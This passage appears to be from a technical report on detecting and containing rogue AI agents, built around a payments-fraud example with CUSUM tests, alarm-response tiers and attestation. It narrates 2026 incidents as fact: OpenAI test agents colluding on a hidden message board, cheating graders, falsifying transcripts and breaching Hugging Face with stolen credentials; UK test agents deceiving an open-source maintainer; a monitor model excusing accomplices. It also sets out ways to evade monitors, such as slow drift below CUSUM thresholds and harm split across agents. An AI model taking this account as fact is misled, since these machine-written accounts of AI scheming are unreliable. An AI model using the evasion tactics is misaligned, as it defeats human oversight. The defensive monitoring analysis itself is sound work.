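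Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how false alarms cluster within episodes. One agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password for releasing software, while a probe read the second agent's activations before each of its outputs. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless episodes. If these false alarms had been independent, 69% of harmless episodes would have contained at least one, but 59% did. A system that halted at the first alarm would therefore have stopped most harmless episodes. The probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, but only about a quarter of the calls it flagged were leaks.

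Dependence also limits what a second detector adds. Two detectors that each miss 10% of rogue sessions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if both fail on the same well-written frauds. A company should therefore combine detectors that fail in different ways. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), an LLM judge caught all the agents that had abruptly changed their goal but only 18% of those working from corrupted data. In the same set of runs, a statistical monitor caught all the agents working from corrupted data.

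Dubey takes the highest score that each healthy run reaches and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maxima exceeds it. This fixes the false positive rate for whole runs, so he doesn't have to guess how errors cluster, but it assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones in length and content.

### Slow drift and the cumulative-sum test

Some rogue behaviour never produces a high score. A compromised approver could split large invoices among several accomplices and stay just below every supplier's limit. The number of payments between €8,000 and €10,000 would rise slightly, but the count on any single day would look normal.

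A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. It updates a running score *S* with each new value:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here *x(t)* is the number of standard deviations by which day *t*'s count exceeds the normal average, and *S* starts at 0. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift one wants to detect. Subtracting it makes *S* tend to fall during normal operation. Without it, random variation could push *S* above *h* when nothing is wrong. The lower limit of 0 prevents a run of low counts from building up a negative score that would delay a later alarm.

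In the following example, *k* is 0.5, *h* is 4, and the approver starts splitting invoices on day 6.

| Day | x | S |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 1.5 | **4.2** |
| 12 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The highest single value is 1.6, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would never go off. The CUSUM test raises an alarm on day 11, the sixth day of the fraud.

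A lower *h* would give earlier alarms but more false ones. The next table shows this trade-off for *k* = 0.5. The averages come from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed values. The delay is for a rise of one standard deviation.

| h | Alarm in the example | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | Day 9 | 39 days | 4 days |
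| 4 | Day 11 | 340 days | 8 days |
| 6 | None by day 12 | 2,600 days | 12 days |

Raising *h* by 1 delays detection by about two days and nearly triples the time between false alarms. An *h* of 4 seems high enough for a single agent, but a provider running the test on 1,000 agents would get about three false alarms a day.

According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM test detects a change with close to the shortest possible delay when the false alarm rate is very low. This result depends on knowing how the values behave before and after the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls the usual assumptions about normal behaviour impractical for the text that language models read and write. Payment counts are easier to describe statistically than text, but they still vary by weekday and at the end of the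 month. The provider should run the test on a year of normal counts and use the result to set the threshold *h*.

Tests on language models have had mixed results. Dubey ran a CUSUM on the errors of a small model that predicts an agent's next step. On one set of runs, it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs. Fixed checks that recomputed the agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% with no false alarms, and 96% when they also confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The CUSUM missed slow drift towards another goal because each step remained predictable from the steps before it. A CUSUM only adds up the deviations it is given, so to detect slow drift, *x* should measure the distance from a fixed baseline.

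The settings also transfer poorly between models. A monitor that Dubey moved from a Qwen agent to a Llama agent without recalibrating it flagged 75% of healthy runs. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. With the full conversation history in context, the models' performance declined from the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline.

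An attacker can also act slowly enough to keep the rise below *k*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would trigger an alarm after about 100 days on average. A smaller *k* would detect it sooner but would need a higher *h* to avoid false alarms, which would delay the detection of larger shifts.

### What reviewers miss

The usual remedy for an imprecise detector is to have a person review its alarms, but people pay less attention when nearly every case is harmless. The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. In each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after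 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Neither point explains the decline within a session as easily. In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This may be because people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, though the two kinds of request also differ in other ways.

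The classifier is less reliable on harder cases. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what its user wanted. In a separate stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, 81% of the dangerous actions got through, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* That figure is weak evidence because it comes from a second-hand summary and another language model made most of the judgements. But it fits Anthropic's explanation that the classifier often detects the danger but is wrong about whether the user has consented to it.

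OWASP lists reviewer overload as a separate threat, T10, because an attacker can cause it deliberately. Its Playbook 5 recommends sorting the queue by risk, limiting the number of notifications, adding short explanations and spreading the work among reviewers. The provider also needs a rule for days when the queue overflows. If held payments are released automatically after an hour, an attacker can get one through by triggering enough false alarms to keep the reviewers busy for that hour. High-risk payments should stay on hold until someone has checked them.

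### Matching the response to the alarm

A company can justify a mild response on much weaker evidence than a severe one. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that the response prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of responding if it is not. On average, the response is worthwhile if:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose each fraud costs €8,000 and each false hold on a payment costs €15 in staff time and delay. Holding payments is worthwhile if more than about 0.2% of alarms are real, so the detector's precision of 0.9% is enough. The 1,000 false holds cost €15,000 a day, while the 9.5 correct ones save €76,000. Stopping all of a customer's agents for an afternoon might cost €2,000, so it would be worthwhile only if at least one alarm in five were real.

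This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the fraud. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of frauds, like Anthropic's testers, the holds would save about €10,300, which is less than they would cost. The reviewer should therefore do more than glance at a screen and click, for example by phoning the supplier on the number already on file.

The company should also ask whether it can undo the agent's action. It may never recover a bank transfer to a fraudster, so a moderately suspicious transfer should wait. A database lookup changes nothing, so the agent can carry on while the system records the alarm, unless the data are sensitive. The responses themselves also differ in how easily the company can reverse them:

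| Response | In the payments system | Cost of a false alarm | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold one transfer | One late payment | Release the transfer |
| Block | Refuse one transfer and tell the approver why | A retry or an unfinished task | Submit the payment again |
| Reduce permissions | Allow payments only to suppliers the payer has paid before | New suppliers wait | Restore the permissions |
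| Isolate | Cut off the approver and freeze its memory and messages | All approvals stop | Reconnect it and clear the backlog |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the payer's access to the bank | All payments stop | Issue new credentials |

#### Pausing and blocking

Anthropic's classifier shows how a mild response can make false alarms tolerable. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless tool calls and misses 6.6% of the agent's excessive actions. A slower second stage reviews only the flagged calls, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to the 17% mentioned above.

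If every alarm ended the session, a false-alarm rate of just 0.4% per call would end 55% of normal 200-call sessions early, assuming independent errors. Instead, the system refuses the call and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a human.

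Allowing retries is suitable for an honest agent that has overstepped, but a hijacked approver could use the reasons for each refusal to learn where the limits are. The payments company should allow the approver few retries and count attempts for the same invoice together, even if they come from different agents.

Anthropic also varies the response at handoffs between agents. Its classifier can block a task before one agent delegates it to another. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but an alarm only adds a warning to the results. A warning may be enough for a coding agent, which can inspect the work again, but it would be too weak between the approver and the payer, because the payer's next step is final.

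#### Reducing permissions and isolating the agent

OWASP's Playbook 6, which covers rogue agents, concentrates on more severe steps. It recommends isolating a detected rogue agent together with its memory and communication history, and immediately restricting its access to networks and other systems. It also recommends automatically disabling unauthorised agent processes. For suspicious behaviour, it recommends downgrading the agent's permissions until someone has reviewed the anomaly.

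Stopping the agent's program does not stop the effects of the messages it has sent or the memory it has written. If the approver has already queued five payment instructions, the payer may still carry them out. If the approver has written a false account number into a shared memory, another agent may use it next week. The operator should hold undelivered messages, find out which agents received the earlier ones, and copy the memory before anyone cleans it, because deleting the only copy would permanently destroy the evidence.

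Isolating one agent usually does less damage than stopping the whole system. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for this purpose, compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has failed. If the company runs several copies of the invoice reader, it can isolate one and keep reading invoices with the others. But the approver coordinates the other agents, so isolating it stops all payments unless a human or a clean replacement can take over.

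Automatic isolation also gives attackers a way to halt the service, since they can send text that makes an honest agent look rogue. Isolation should therefore require strong evidence, such as a second approver missing from the inventory or a confirmed transfer to an account not on file. An anomaly score alone should lead only to a hold or a temporary reduction in permissions.

#### Revoking credentials and reviewing the case

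Passwords and access tokens that an agent has copied elsewhere still work after the agent is cut off. The operator has to revoke them, along with any credentials the agent created or passed on, at the bank, the database and every other service that accepts them. If a transfer is in progress, the operator should check with the bank whether it went through before starting a replacement agent, which might otherwise pay the supplier again.

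The reviewer then has to establish whether the alarm was correct, how the behaviour began, and what else the agent touched. There is little good data on how long this takes for rogue agents. In a WanAware survey of IT leaders, cited by IT Brew, about 90% were confident of finding and removing a rogue agent, while 26% expected to know its effects within minutes. These are opinions, and WanAware sells monitoring. For security breaches in general, *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A transfer takes far less time than either kind of investigation, so the hold has to come before the investigation.

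#### Restoring the agent

Playbook 6 has no step for returning an agent to work. Playbook 2, on memory poisoning, covers part of this by recommending that operators keep snapshots of memory and roll back to an earlier, validated state. The snapshot has to predate the compromise, which may have happened weeks before the alarm. The operator then removes the cause, issues new credentials and tests the agent on old invoices, as after any configuration change. The agent can start again with reduced permissions.

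Dubey tested automatic recovery on 55 runs in which an agent had produced a wrong answer. His system restarted each run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Retrying alone fixed 16% of the runs, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. However, when a tool kept returning bad results, the agent fetched them again. A restored invoice reader would likewise read the same hidden line unless someone had removed the invoice. AcMAS, which corrects a model's activations, has a similar limit because it leaves false entries in memory.

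#### Watching for the agent's return

Playbook 6's last reactive step is to watch for blocked agents that try to rejoin under another identity. A list of blocked names would not catch an attacker who registers the second approver again as "approver-3". The operator can also compare new agents with the blocked one by their code, standing instructions, network address, the account that registered them, and the bank accounts they try to pay. None of these comparisons is conclusive, because legitimate copies of an agent share code and instructions, and an attacker can change most of the rest.

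The operator can make a return harder by requiring a human to approve every new agent before it receives credentials. The operator should also keep the fraudster's bank account on a block list after closing the case, since a new agent working for the same fraudster may try to send money there again.

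## What monitoring misses, in principle and in the incidents of 2026

All of these responses start with an alarm, and some rogue agents never trigger one. Behavioural detectors share several blind spots that a better model or threshold would not fix, though each has a partial remedy. In the incidents of 2026, people also investigated alarms and then let the agents carry on.

### Backdoors before their trigger

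Suppose an attacker has put a backdoor in the payer's model that redirects a transfer only when the invoice carries a certain reference number. On every other invoice, the payer behaves exactly like a clean one. For any trace *t* without the trigger:

P(t | backdoored payer) = P(t | clean payer)

The two payers' traces have the same distribution, so a detector that reads only traces will flag both payers equally often, however long it observes them. If it flags 1% of the clean payer's sessions, it will also flag 1% of the backdoored payer's, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

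The argument assumes identical behaviour, which a real backdoor may not achieve. Installing the backdoor changes the model's weights, which could slightly change how the payer words its messages or orders its tool calls. A detector that reads activations might also find traces of the hidden rule. Mohsin and Rahman's probe identified agents with tampered models, but those agents had a rogue goal to pursue in the conversation, so the result may not apply to a dormant backdoor.

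There is little research on slow attacks. Chu sorts attacks by when they take effect: within one model call, within one session, across sessions, or through something already in the model's weights or training data. Of the survey's 144 classifications of papers, only nine concern the two slower classes at the levels of multi-agent coordination, the wider ecosystem and governance. Chu also claims that no surveyed benchmark tests the slower classes. That seems too strong, since the survey includes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight backdoor strategies.

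Testers can try to set off the trigger before deployment. If it occurs in a share *q* of ordinary invoices, the chance that a replay of *n* invoices contains it is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If a trigger occurs in one invoice in 100,000, a replay of 1,000 invoices has a 1% chance of including it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000 invoices. An attacker can make the chance practically zero by using a random 20-digit reference number as the trigger, so testers also have to guess what kind of trigger an attacker would choose.

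The company has a better chance to catch the backdoor when the trigger fires. The account rule can stop the first fraudulent transfer, whatever caused it. If the backdoor does something that no rule covers, the attacker may complete at least one action before anyone notices.

Poisoned memory can take weeks to have an effect, and Chu warns that there may be no detectable anomaly either when the memory changes or when the agent later uses it. Detection depends on whether the log links each memory entry to the document it came from, so that a monitor can check that source when the agent uses the entry for a payment.

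### Baselines that already contain rogue behaviour

Rogue traces distort a learned baseline more when they are more common. Suppose the payment provider records 100,000 sessions and sets its threshold so that the 100 highest-scoring sessions (0.1%) exceed it. If 500 of the recorded sessions are rogue and have the highest scores, 400 of them fall below the threshold, so the detector would miss about 80% of similar frauds in future. If only ten were rogue, the threshold would be almost the same as without them, and all ten would exceed it.

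Other detectors can fail with much less contamination. An embedding detector will accept a fraudulent message if its store of normal messages contains a single copy of that message.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a log can badly misrepresent normal work. OpenAI's agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, and the research organisation METR examined the part of the store that the agents mainly used. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages and files. In a sample of the remaining entries, more than 90% concerned cheating on the agents' tests, and METR's impression was that fewer than 5% looked like legitimate use. A detector trained on this log would probably have flagged ordinary package downloads as anomalous. There is no sign that OpenAI trained one on it, so the case shows only that such a log can arise.

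Counting violations without regard to severity can also mislead. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while more serious violations, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

Written rules avoid this problem because they need no past traces. For a learned baseline, the payments company can generate clean traces by running known invoices through a new, isolated copy of the system. It can also have people review a random sample of old traces. If they find no rogue behaviour in 300 traces, the company can be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the old traces contain it. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 traces.

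### Harm spread across many agents

The approver in the earlier example hid a fraud by splitting it into five payments. A group of agents can hide one by dividing it among themselves. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 vendor checkers, each of which makes an average of 100 database lookups a day with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who wants to copy the supplier database has each agent make one extra lookup. No single agent stands out, because one lookup is only 0.1 standard deviations. For the group, the deviation is:

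z = δ√n / σ = 1 × √1,000 / 10 ≈ 3.2

Here *δ* is the number of extra lookups per agent, *n* is the number of agents and *σ* is the standard deviation for one agent. A deviation of 3.2 would trigger many alarms.

This assumes that the agents' counts vary independently, but in practice they rise and fall together with the number of invoices. If a shared cause typically moves every agent's count by 2% from day to day, the deviation for the group falls to about 0.5, too small to notice. The provider should therefore count lookups per invoice, which removes most of the shared variation.

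In the Hugging Face attack, some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and several crashed or ended their runs as a result. Someone who read only one of these agents' transcripts might have concluded that the agent had merely failed its task. METR had to trace messages between agents to discover that these failures were part of a coordinated effort. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

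The attack is only partial evidence for this blind spot, because many agents also did plainly forbidden things, such as using other people's credentials. A monitor that read one transcript at a time could have caught those agents but would have missed how they were organised.

Chu claims more broadly that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack localised at another. This is close to true by definition, since an attack that stays in one layer leaves nothing to find elsewhere. But real attacks often have effects in several layers. For example, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both discovered misconduct by their agents through general security monitoring of networks and accounts.

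The remedy is to combine records from all agents and compare totals, message patterns and shared destinations. For the payment provider, this means pooling data from different customers, who may object. The provider can reduce the privacy risk by pooling only counts and account numbers hashed with a secret key. The key is needed because account numbers follow a fixed format and are easy to guess.

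### Spread before review

If each affected agent affects one more per round, one agent becomes two, then four, eight, 16 and 32 after five rounds. With rounds of two minutes and a review that takes ten, 32 agents would be affected by the time the reviewer finished with the first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the expected number after *t* rounds is:

N(t) = (1 + s)<sup>t</sup>

A check that blocks half of the harmful messages would reduce the 32 agents to about eight (1.5<sup>5</sup>), and one that blocks 80% would reduce them to about 2.5 (1.2<sup>5</sup>). Even a mediocre filter between agents can be very useful, because blocking a message also reduces the spread in every later round.

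Doubling cannot continue once most agents are affected, so in the four-agent payments system it would end after two rounds. Doubling also does not describe the Hugging Face attack well, because growth slowed. METR reports that over 50 agents had found the main message board within a few hours of the first message, and that roughly 1,200 took part within five days. Starting from one agent, it takes between five and six doublings to reach 50 and just over ten to reach 1,200, so about half of the doublings took hours and the rest took days. Later growth came largely from new sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, which found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

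The attack itself spread much faster, because the agents were already reading the same board. After one agent posted a working method, hundreds turned to Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, some perhaps only briefly. A shared channel can thus spread a compromise from one agent to hundreds in a single round, before a per-agent review could help.

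Operators therefore need to be able to freeze a shared channel or memory immediately, as well as individual agents. They also have to remove what the agents leave behind. OpenAI took its compromised package store offline on 5 July and rebuilt it, but agents set up a new message board there on 8 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Operators need to monitor a rebuilt system as they did the old one, and also watch for the earlier misuse.

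### Monitors that share the agents' errors

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may treat the agents' mistakes as acceptable. This risk arose in METR's investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and only six days on site. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits.

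METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's review did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review, also by GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board, who were its accomplices.

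This does not prove that the shared model caused the error. METR did not report having another company's model do the same review, and about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a different, internal OpenAI model. Any language model might tend to accept the point of view of a long first-person transcript. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying about its findings, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

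A company can reduce the risk by using a model from another developer, as Apollo Research's results also suggested, and by having people check a sample of the verdicts. It can also insert known violations among the traces to measure how many the judge excuses. It should instruct the judge to compare actions with the written statement of authority and to ignore approvals that appear only in the agents' own messages.

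Switching to another model can be difficult in an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models first refused to analyse the company's attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

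### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents gained access to the company's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

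Hugging Face and METR differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The disagreement illustrates how conclusions about motive can depend on the available record, since Hugging Face had logs of some 17,600 actions but not the reasoning behind them.

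#### Who noticed first

OpenAI staff noticed the warning signs first, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its systems. The chronology below comes from the two companies' reports.

| Date (2026) | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to misuse the package store in June |
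| 27 June | A security tool detected systematic probing of OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | OpenAI found an intruder with administrator rights, shut the store down and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face linked several suspicious signals on its systems | It removed the intruder and published a disclosure on 16 July |
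| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the active tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | The companies compared evidence and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the final containment. Slow detection explains only part of the delay, because the responders on 27 June correctly identified both the test and the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response, who decided whether testing should resume, did not know about the board or appreciate its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

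The alert of 19 July did not detect the attack on Hugging Face either. It was triggered by agents separately breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents to the attack, although it had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. The two investigations were finally linked when Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files as ones it had already replaced.

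Between the alarm at 12:03 UTC and the first steps to stop the tests at 17:37, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI system that stores passwords and keys. Automatically pausing the affected tests could have prevented much of this, but false alarms would then interrupt legitimate research.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The company believed it was dealing with an outside attacker and did not know which model was involved. Its detector did not need access to the agents' prompts, messages or reasoning, because their effects on its servers were suspicious enough. Even so, the agents had been inside its systems for up to two days over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week,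 which suggests that responders did not always get such signals that quickly before.

#### Which records held the signal

OpenAI had the evidence in several places. The package store contained the messages, network and account logs recorded some of their effects, and the transcripts contained the agents' plans. According to OpenAI, the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. But the company had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding agents and covered research tests less.

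This complicates the case for leaving reasoning out of the log, as Agent Flight Recorder does. A company that rents its models may not have access to the full reasoning, but one that does would lose a valuable signal by discarding it. METR suggests that the agents may have ignored their reasoning as a source of evidence because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Agents that learned to expect a monitor to read their reasoning might write less openly, so the signal may not last.

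The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to corrupt the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately read. But METR found falsified transcripts among those OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the monitors used another copy of the log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR also found that its automatic search had missed some falsified calls, including those of the agent that founded the message board.

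Difficulty with a task was a useful warning sign, though it is not itself misconduct. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they had to reason. An operator could therefore most closely watch agents that keep working on a task without making progress. For example, an approver that has repeatedly failed to match an invoice might deserve a human's attention before it finds a forbidden way to finish.

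#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that no legitimate agent should touch, and regular tests of whether the alarms work.

The new procedure for alarms addresses the failure of 27 June more directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot prove within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, responders could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

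OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, which means by 10 July. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but nobody outside the company has tested it. OpenAI developed this monitor after it knew what to look for, and the company does not give a false positive rate. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the tests.

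### The UK's 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

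Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible without going beyond its scope.

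In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Both were outside AISI and recognised the danger without access to the agent's trace.

AISI's own general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour had begun. It flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched every run with automatic tools and expert reviewers, and found the full set of 19 actions.

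The quick response limited the damage, but detection depended partly on luck. AISI allowed the agents to use the internet, so an ordinary connection to a website did not count as a deviation. An agent that sent the same deceptive messages without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, and it had no monitor that compared their actions with the task during the tests.

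AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. Monitors that check each run separately could also miss links between runs. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A record of the accounts and files that agents create outside the system would help to connect such runs.

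### The Medicare case and Manifold's ledger

Detection took much longer in the case Arora described, in which an OpenAI agent got around a refusal by Australia's Medicare website. The agent gained access in June 2026, OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. A monitor that treated the refusal as a warning sign could have raised an alarm in June.

The AI security company Manifold Security has collected a larger set of cases. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, its ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026, all of which occurred between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days.

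That figure includes the investigation, any repairs, and the time a company took to decide what to publish, as well as the time taken to detect the incident. AISI, for instance, detected its incident after about three days but published its report only after investigating and notifying the people affected. The figure also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack ten days after the breach began on 11 July. Counting from 26 May, when its agents first used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face, would give 56 days, though OpenAI has found no evidence that the earlier activity was part of the same incident.

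Few disclosures contain enough detail to improve a detector. IT Brew reports that 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. Without the model, instructions and settings, a company cannot reproduce the behaviour or check whether its own monitor would catch it.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from such a ledger either. Suppose there were 1,000 rogue incidents in the period and companies published 59 of them. The ledger would look much as it does now whether companies had quietly stopped the other 941 at an early stage or nobody had ever noticed them. Companies have little reason to publish an alarm that worked, and they cannot publish an incident they missed. The ledger also omits the total number of agent runs, so nobody can use it to calculate how often agents go rogue.

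Many of the best-documented cases also come from training or testing, where operators had removed safeguards and given agents very difficult tasks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that the company uses in its products. This is OpenAI's own result and covers only one kind of task, but it is a reason not to apply the rates from these incidents to a payments system. The incidents are better evidence of how organisations respond to alarms, because people can overlook or misjudge a warning in any setting.

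More detailed investigations would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and its investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

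The payments company can collect data on its own agents without waiting for better public data. For every confirmed case and every staged fraud, it can record when the first unauthorised action occurred, when the first alarm went off, when a person understood the alarm, and when the agent stopped. Had OpenAI measured these times separately in June, it would have found that the longest gap was between the alarm and the decision to stop.

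## What attestation would have to prove and what trusted hardware proves now

Attestation would give a monitor signed evidence for some of what it now has to infer from the payer's behaviour. How much it would cover depends on what that evidence proves, and people use the word "attestation" for at least five different claims.

### Five claims about one payment

Suppose the payer receives an instruction to transfer €8,000. Before acting on it, the payer's harness could demand evidence for each of these claims:

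| Claim | In the payments system | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The instruction came from the approver | A signature made with the approver's secret key |
| Software | The approver's machine runs the company's unaltered harness | A hash of the software, signed by the machine's processor |
| Model | That machine loaded the weights the company tested | A signed hash of the weights |
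| Output | Those weights produced this instruction from this prompt | A proof or signed record linking weights, prompt and output |
| Authority | The approver was allowed to give this instruction | A comparison with its statement of authority |

Proving the sender, software, model and output would not stop the payment to the fraudster in the invoice example, where a hidden line about a change of bank led the approver to skip the vendor check and instruct the payer. The approver signed the instruction with its own key. It was running the harness the company installed and the weights the company tested, and those weights produced the instruction from the prompt they received. All four pieces of evidence would therefore be genuine.

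An agent that drifts from its task would pass the same four checks. So would a model with a dormant backdoor, if the backdoor was already in the weights when the company first hashed them.

Attestation works better against planted agents and unauthorised changes. It could expose a second approver running unknown software, or a payer whose model someone has swapped. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the malicious version was an official release. A company that accepted the update would have added the new hash to its list of approved software.

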